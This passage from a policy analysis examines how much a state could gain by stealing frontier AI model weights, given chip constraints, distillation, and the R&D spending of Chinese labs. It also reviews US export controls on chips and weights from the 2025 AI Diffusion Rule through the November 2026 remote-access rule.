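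AI companies spend a minority of their R&D money on final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. They estimated the cost of the Chinese companies' final runs from the computation that each released model required.

| Company | R&D computing over a year | Final training runs | Share |
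|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video models and falls to about 12 per cent without them.

Denain and Wu warn that spending is an imperfect measure of computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs. But spending is the better measure for a state deciding how to divide its chips, since chips that sit idle between experiments aren't serving users either.

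Suppose that China devotes 1.7 million H100-equivalents, half of its estimated stock, to leading models, and that it normally divides them evenly between R&D and serving. If theft replaces only the final training runs, it frees between 82,000 and 192,000 chips. At 1.4 coding agents per chip, those chips could run about 110,000 to 270,000 agents, in addition to the 1.2 million that the serving half can already run. If the state stopped all R&D and used those chips for serving too, it could run 2.4 million agents in total.

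An even split may overstate the share of chips used for training. Corvino estimated Chinese computing needs at about 128,000 chips for training and 431,000 for serving. If that ratio is closer to the truth, stopping all training would add at most 30 per cent to the chips available for serving.

Theft also frees the chips used for experiments if the state only wants to run the stolen model. To improve the model, the state has to find out which changes work, and it can learn only some of that from the weights. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai spends about the same share on final runs as OpenAI does. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but they give little reason to think that copying makes experiments unnecessary.

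### How theft changes the case for training

In the earlier example, the stolen model raised the value of serving by half and left the value of the successor unchanged. Two other effects could change the successor's value.

Without the theft, a successor that modestly improved on the state's own models would have been worth having, but it may add nothing once the state has a stronger stolen model. If the successor's added value also fell by half, the best share of chips for training at an 18-month horizon would drop from 31 to 10 per cent.

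The stolen model can help build its successor by writing training data, judging the new model's answers, and assisting with research. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, and notes that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. At DeepSeek's average output per chip, 1,000 chips could generate that many tokens in about a day, or in 11 days if the stolen model ran ten times more slowly. The model's owner could not block the requests or detect a pattern in them, because the thief would be running the model on its own chips. If the theft raised the value of serving by half and the value of the successor by half too, the best division of chips would be the same as before the theft. The thief would still need to run its own reinforcement learning, which distillation does not fully replace.

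The balance between serving and training also shifts as the stolen model ages. With a nine-month lead, serving the model is worth most in the first few months, so the state might delay training at first. But Epoch AI takes three months as a plausible length for a training run, and experiments have to come first. A state that wanted a replacement ready after nine months would probably have to start the experiments within the first few months. It could skip them only if it were confident of stealing the next model too, and the owner may have improved its security by then.

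### What serving returns to a developer

For an ordinary developer, serving users takes chips away from research but also supports it. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim said that a chip shortage compounds because a developer with fewer users gets less training data and less revenue, and so can buy fewer chips for the next round.

Serving a model can bring in large revenue. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to its stock-market filing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The ratio of revenue to computing costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72 in the third quarter, according to the investment research firm Sacra. These costs include research, so the ratio understates the revenue from each dollar spent on serving.

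Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the industry to settle at an even split between training and inference, with gross margins on inference of about 75 per cent, according to SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI. At that margin, each dollar spent on inference brings in four dollars, enough to cover that dollar and another for training, with two left over. Anthropic's second-quarter figures would fit this if half of its computing went to serving customers. But the company has not published the split, and SmarterX's Paul Roetzer is sceptical of the margin.

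A state using a stolen model in secret would forgo much of this income, because it could let ministries, the army and a few trusted companies use the model but could not advertise it. The loss matters less to a state than to a company. Governments can pay for chips from taxes, and where export controls bind, money is not the main limit on how many chips a buyer can get.

The lost data may be harder to replace. Developers learn from users which tasks a model fails at and what people want from it, and they would learn much less from a few thousand officials than from millions of customers. Miller thought China already had a version of this problem. He told ChinaTalk that the Chinese government seemed to prefer industrial uses of AI to consumer ones, although much of what developers learn comes from consumer and business products.

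A thief could try to keep both the revenue and the data by selling the stolen model as a domestic one. Odd behaviour would not necessarily expose the theft, because it could have other causes. Denain and Wu mention a finding by the company Andon Labs that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which could come from distillation or from AI-written text on the web. But the owner could question the disguised model at length and compare its answers with those of the original, and every new customer would give investigators another possible route to the model.

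Keeping a stolen model secret does little to limit its use in research, because a laboratory can run it privately for its own researchers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz calls "closing the loop", or using models to build better models, the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Research is therefore probably the best use of a stolen model for a thief that wants serving to help training.

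### Evidence from Chinese laboratories

Chinese laboratories have run short of chips for both serving and training models. Z.ai limited sign-ups for its coding product after its GLM 4.7 model proved too popular, and Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. Reports of delayed models followed in late November 2026.

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. People familiar with the matter told Reuters (carried by The Business Times) that the company then hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but that new American restrictions on renting chips abroad could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expected the gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4,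 would then not arrive until mid-2027. It also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

This suggests that the companies had eased the choice between serving and training by renting chips abroad for training. If they lose those chips, every chip they use for training at home is one they can't use to serve customers. Rental prices offer some further evidence. According to a price index in The Business Times, the hourly price of a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 to $7.19, between the end of October and late November, while Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. A fall that small could have other causes.

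Chips only partly explain Z.ai's delay. One of the Reuters sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly delayed GLM-5.5, before the new chip restrictions could affect it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Moonshot began distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access. All the sources are anonymous, and a company that is behind schedule for technical reasons might prefer to blame Washington. Z.ai also released the smaller GLM-5.4 in the same week, which shows that a laboratory can respond to a shortage by redesigning an existing model.

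Stolen weights would solve one of these problems by giving the thief a teacher model that nobody could take away, but they would not provide more chips to train a student model. Although the restrictions limit how many copies of the stolen model the thief can run, they could raise the value of a theft in the longer run by slowing domestic developers. If those developers improved their models half as fast, a stolen model with a nine-month lead could stay ahead for 18 months.

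China's chip shortage may not last. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said tighter restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to speed up its own chip development.

### One national fleet or rival firms

The rule about the last chip applies to a whole country only if chips can move between owners. If a company with a tenth of the country's chips stole a model that produced 50 per cent more output per chip, the country's total output would rise by only 5 per cent, because the other nine-tenths would still run weaker models. A government that pooled the chips could raise output by up to 50 per cent, though the gain would be smaller in practice because many tasks don't benefit from a better model.

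Markets can move chips too. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX describes training its model Grok 5 at one of the data centres where it also rents capacity to its rival Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to pay a total of $1.25 billion a month for the capacity it rents, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Such deals allocate chips to whoever will pay most, without a planner having to identify that buyer.

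Ways of getting more computing are slower and more expensive than the rule assumes. According to Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has little room to adjust in the short run. When it needed more in the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5 billion on short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, which helped turn an operating profit into a loss. Renting from rivals is also risky. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could put their own needs first and learn about its business. A Chinese company with stolen weights would have much more to hide from a cloud supplier than Anthropic does.

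A central planner could also end duplicated research. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about $300 million in a year on R&D computing other than final training runs. If half of that went on questions both were investigating, split equally between them, a merged programme would save about $75 million by doing that work once. That is 1.3 times what the two companies spent on final runs, so pooling research could free at least as much computing as stealing a finished model. However, no one has measured how much the companies' experiments overlap, and some repetition is useful because rival teams try different things and catch each other's mistakes.

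The planner would have no prices to guide decisions, and laboratories would all insist that their experiments mattered most, while ministries would say the same about their agents. Moving work between types of chip is also difficult. According to Forlini, Anthropic says it took years of investment to build the software that assigns its work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A Chinese planner would need similar software for chips from Huawei and several smaller domestic brands, as well as legal and smuggled Nvidia hardware, and would have only a few months to build it before the stolen model lost most of its lead.

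## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and later controls on weights and computing

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world and added an export control on model weights. The government never enforced it. In November 2026 a new rule formally cancelled it, removed the control on weights, and restricted the computing power that overseas data centres supply to Chinese companies. American export rules now restrict the chips a thief would need to run a stolen model, but no longer include a control specific to model weights.

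### Country tiers, caps and approved data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added to existing controls on chip sales to China and other countries of concern. The bureau had based the earlier controls on the view that hostile armed forces and intelligence services could do harm with even a few advanced chips. The new rule dealt with large numbers of chips going to all other countries. It covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, about 30 per cent of the H100's, and some less powerful chips with high performance for their area.

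A company's chances of getting these chips depended on where it was based and where it wanted to install them.

| Destination | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Local companies needed no licence if they certified how they would use the chips |
| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | BIS would normally refuse a licence |
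| All other countries | BIS would normally grant licences up to a national cap, then refuse |

The rule's cap on chip exports was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could double it for a government that promised to protect the chips. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per customer per year, needed no licence.

Companies could far exceed the cap if BIS approved their data centres. An approved company from outside the partner group could install up to the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in a country at the start of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. Companies from the United States and its 18 partners could get a single approval for sites around the world, but could put no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the partner group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies with this approval also had to keep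 at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

BIS set the limits for approved data centres to keep their clusters about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. The limits were therefore loose for anyone who only wanted to run a model. Even the 50,000 H100s allowed under the basic national cap would run about 70,000 coding agents, at the rate of 1.4 agents per chip in NVIDIA's H200 results.

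### The control on weights

The rule also added an entry for model weights to the government's list of controlled items, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with 10^26 or more operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses a trillion parameters per token would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the training data did not.

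BIS would normally refuse permission to send such weights to a company based outside the United States and its 18 partners. It also claimed authority over weights trained abroad if the developer had used chips subject to American export rules. A country that used its full cap of 50,000 H100s on one training run could reach 10^26 operations in about two months, if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their arithmetic capacity. The resulting weights would also fall under the American control.

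American and partner companies could store controlled weights abroad without applying for a licence, even outside the partner group, but not in Macau or a country under an arms embargo. The storage site had to meet three paragraphs of the security guidelines that BIS had written for approved data centres. The deadline for complying with those paragraphs was 15 January 2026, eight months after the deadline for the rest of the rule. The rule put no new restrictions on customers who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

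BIS exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models built from them, as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. A third exemption covered any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there was little reason to steal or divert it when a better model was free. The control therefore applied only to closed models more capable than any open one, which are also the models most worth stealing.

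### The reasons for controlling both

BIS argued that the weights are often the hardest part of a model to obtain. Other developers can often find a model's basic design in published work or reverse-engineer it, but the design is useless without trained weights. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the model's safeguards. Because anyone can copy the file and send it across the world instantly, a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to the model's full capabilities.

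Chips mattered because a country without the weights could try to train its own model. That takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, so BIS wanted the largest clusters in places with a low risk of diversion. It cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where no licence was required.

BIS wanted to let some chips and weights leave the United States. It said American developers might need to build large clusters abroad and store models there to serve foreign customers well. It also expected foreign companies to find valuable uses that American ones would miss.

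BIS presented the chip control as a way to stop countries from training an equivalent model. It did not say that the control would also limit what a thief could do with a stolen model, which still needs chips to run. But the rule would have limited a thief's access to chips as well.

### Weights and chips as complements and substitutes

A state needs both weights and chips to run a model, which makes them complements in economic terms. They are also partly substitutes for a state trying to obtain a model, because with enough chips it can train one instead of stealing it.

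Let *q* be the value of one copy of the stolen model and *q*₀(*C*) the value of one copy of the best model that the state could train with its own chips, *C*. In the notation used earlier, the gain from theft is then roughly

(*q* − *q*₀(*C*)) × min(*C*/*c*, *D*).

More chips let the state run more copies of the stolen model, but they also improve its own models, so it gains less from each copy. Suppose that *q* is 1, that the state has work for all its copies, and that the quality of its own models rises in proportion to its chips until it has as many chips as the stolen model's owner.

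| Chips, relative to the owner | Gain per copy | Copies, relative to the owner | Total gain from theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 30 | 21 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 90 | 9 |

For a state with few chips, getting more makes theft more rewarding. Past the halfway point in this example, more chips make theft less rewarding, although the state gets more out of AI overall. Real models do not improve in proportion to chips. China has perhaps a tenth of American computing power, yet its models trail by only months, so it would gain less from each copy of a stolen model than the table shows. But if the quality of China's own models depends only weakly on its chip supply, extra chips would mostly let it run more copies. Selling more chips to a state in that position would make a successful theft more valuable.

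The two controls could also partly make up for each other's failures:

| What goes wrong | What the state gets | What the other control still does |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights | A leading model | Limits the chips available to run it |
| Smugglers deliver chips | More computing power | Stops developers from supplying a leading model to run on them |
| A foreign company trains a leading model on American chips | A new set of weights | Makes it illegal to pass those weights on without a licence |

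Chip smuggling gives a state only as many chips as the smugglers deliver, but one leaked copy of the weights gives it the whole model, and other countries may soon have the model too. That is a good reason to allow chip exports up to a set quantity but refuse most exports of weights.

If both controls failed, nothing in the rule would limit the thief. This could realistically happen, since a state able to break into a leading laboratory can probably also smuggle chips. The chip control would also do little to prevent uses of a stolen model that need only a few servers.

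### Why a licence does not stop a thief

Thieves would not apply for an export licence, so in practice the requirement binds only people who hold the weights lawfully, such as a developer that wants to store them abroad or a cloud company that trains a model for a customer. BIS warned cloud companies in particular about American subsidiaries of foreign firms, which might send the finished weights to their parent companies.

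Licences can still make theft less likely by reducing the number of places where a thief can find the weights. Suppose a developer keeps copies at one site at home and nine abroad, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of theft in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 18 per cent. If BIS refused the foreign sites, that chance would fall to 2 per cent. If BIS allowed them on condition that they halved their risk, it would be about 10 per cent. In practice the risks are not independent, because someone who broke into the developer's network might be able to reach every site.

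Only the rule's security conditions dealt directly with theft. They could have made weights harder to steal at every foreign site, whether or not the thief cared about American law. But they covered only weights stored abroad, because an export rule does not govern a file that stays in the United States. The rule would not have protected a developer's own offices and domestic data centres, so a thief could have attacked those instead if they were easier targets.

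The rule also left a gap for insiders. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export, even inside the United States. BIS exempted regular employees of American and partner companies from this part of the weight control. A stricter rule would have disrupted the work of laboratories, which rely heavily on foreign researchers, but the exemption left companies to decide whom to trust with the weights.

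### Objections and replies

Industry protested the rule, as did American partners and allies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a guide to the later rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Poland and Portugal had clear reason to object. Both belong to NATO and the European Union, but neither was among the 18 partners, so they faced the same cap as countries with much weaker ties to the United States.

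The cap's main drawback for allies was that a foreign agency would decide how large their AI industries could grow. A government planning a national computing centre might reasonably have looked for another supplier. BIS could reply that the cap would seldom affect ordinary buyers, because small orders needed no licence and approved data centres did not count towards the cap. It expected the rule to produce only about 800 extra filings, but that figure does not account for allies' loss of control over their own industries.

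A second objection is that a developer could escape the weight control by publishing its model, which would give it to China along with everyone else. BIS answered that no open model was then known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that small companies and safety researchers benefited from open models. It promised to keep monitoring the risks. Developers also have a commercial reason not to give away their most valuable models.

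However, the exemption would have narrowed the control as open models improved. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the frontier in early 2026. With that lag, the control would have covered each closed model for only a few months. The short coverage is less of a problem because a thief would gain little from the weights once open models had caught up.

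The fixed training threshold is harder to defend. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as five times as much pre-training. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, could therefore perform like one at the threshold if it used ten times as much inference on each task, yet the control would not have covered it. A developer could also use a large model to write training data for a small one, and some of that computing might not have counted toward the threshold, because BIS excluded data preparation.

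BIS called training computation a reasonable proxy for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures. The chip controls also partly covered models that gain ability from long reasoning, because these models need more chip time per task. That limits a state that wants to use such a model widely, but not one that needs it for only a few valuable tasks.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

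Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of the rule. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. No full replacement followed for 18 months. The older controls on China and other countries of concern continued, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing sales of chips like the H200 to China case by case.

The 2025 rule stayed in the regulations during this time, although nobody enforced it. Morrison Foerster says this left companies unsure about parts of the rule that had restated earlier BIS guidance. Without enforcement, the caps could not restrict smuggling through third countries. By Zakaria's median estimate, smugglers brought 312,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, as many as six countries combined could have bought in three years under the standard cap. The caps might have made this smuggling harder,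 but smugglers could also have bought chips from partner countries or approved data centres.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often legally rent advanced chips that they could not buy. BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

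The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap. BIS dated its announcement 15 November, but the rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, meaning that it applies at once while the agency collects comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, names the Treasury and the National Security Council as the bodies that wrote and directed it. ("Super intelligence" replaces "artificial intelligence" in these documents because of an executive order.)

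The rule requires a licence for the chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. A data centre that starts supplying such customers after it has received the chips also needs a licence. The rule does not declare every rental an export. BIS will consider applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

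Data centres that already supplied these customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, they face "future export restrictions", which could cut off their supply of new chips.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Chips for American-owned companies in these countries are exempt if the seller files certain reports.

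"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster, and data centres that operate as one linked system count together. Twelve million TPP is equal to about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their arithmetic capacity, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold is low enough to prevent large training runs.

The threshold is less strict for running a model. About 760 H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s, could hold 31 replicas of the 3-trillion-parameter model and run about 1,060 coding agents, or 1.4 per chip. TPP also doesn't measure memory. Nvidia's GB300 counts as nearly four H100s but ran about 40 times as many agents as the H200 in Nvidia's tests. Based on those results, a data centre at the threshold could run roughly 11,000 agents on GB300s, though the tests probably overstated the H200's disadvantage.

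Even so, the 2026 rule deals with inference more directly than the 2025 rule did. In 2025, partner companies that received chips without a licence had to promise not to rent them out for training a model covered by the weight control, unless the customer was also from the partner group or the United States. The promise did not cover running models. In November 2026, BIS mentioned only training when it summarised the rule's purpose, but it later referred to "training or running" advanced models, and the threshold applies to both.

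The rule could also affect a state that ran its stolen weights only at home, by forcing ordinary work back to China. By Zakaria's estimate, Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad. If they moved all that work home, it would take up about 30 per cent of the chips inside China and leave fewer for a stolen model. To keep the same capacity abroad without licences, the companies would need more than 1,300 unlinked data centres, each just below the threshold. They may lose only part of this capacity, because BIS can grant licences and some of the rented chips may run exempt recommendation systems.

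### What remains of the control on weights

Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule removes ECCN 4E091. BIS kept only some parts of the 2025 rule that concern chips, including its worldwide authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. It also kept an exception that lets private companies handle such chips to design, make or store them.

The United States therefore no longer has an export control written specifically for model weights. Sending software abroad or offering it for download there can still count as an export under older rules, and stealing weights is still a crime. But developers no longer have to meet the 2025 rule's security conditions before storing a leading model in another country.

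BIS could also have demanded such security as a condition of the new chip licences. In the five newly restricted countries, however, American-owned companies are exempt from the licence requirement, and they are the most likely to store American weights there.
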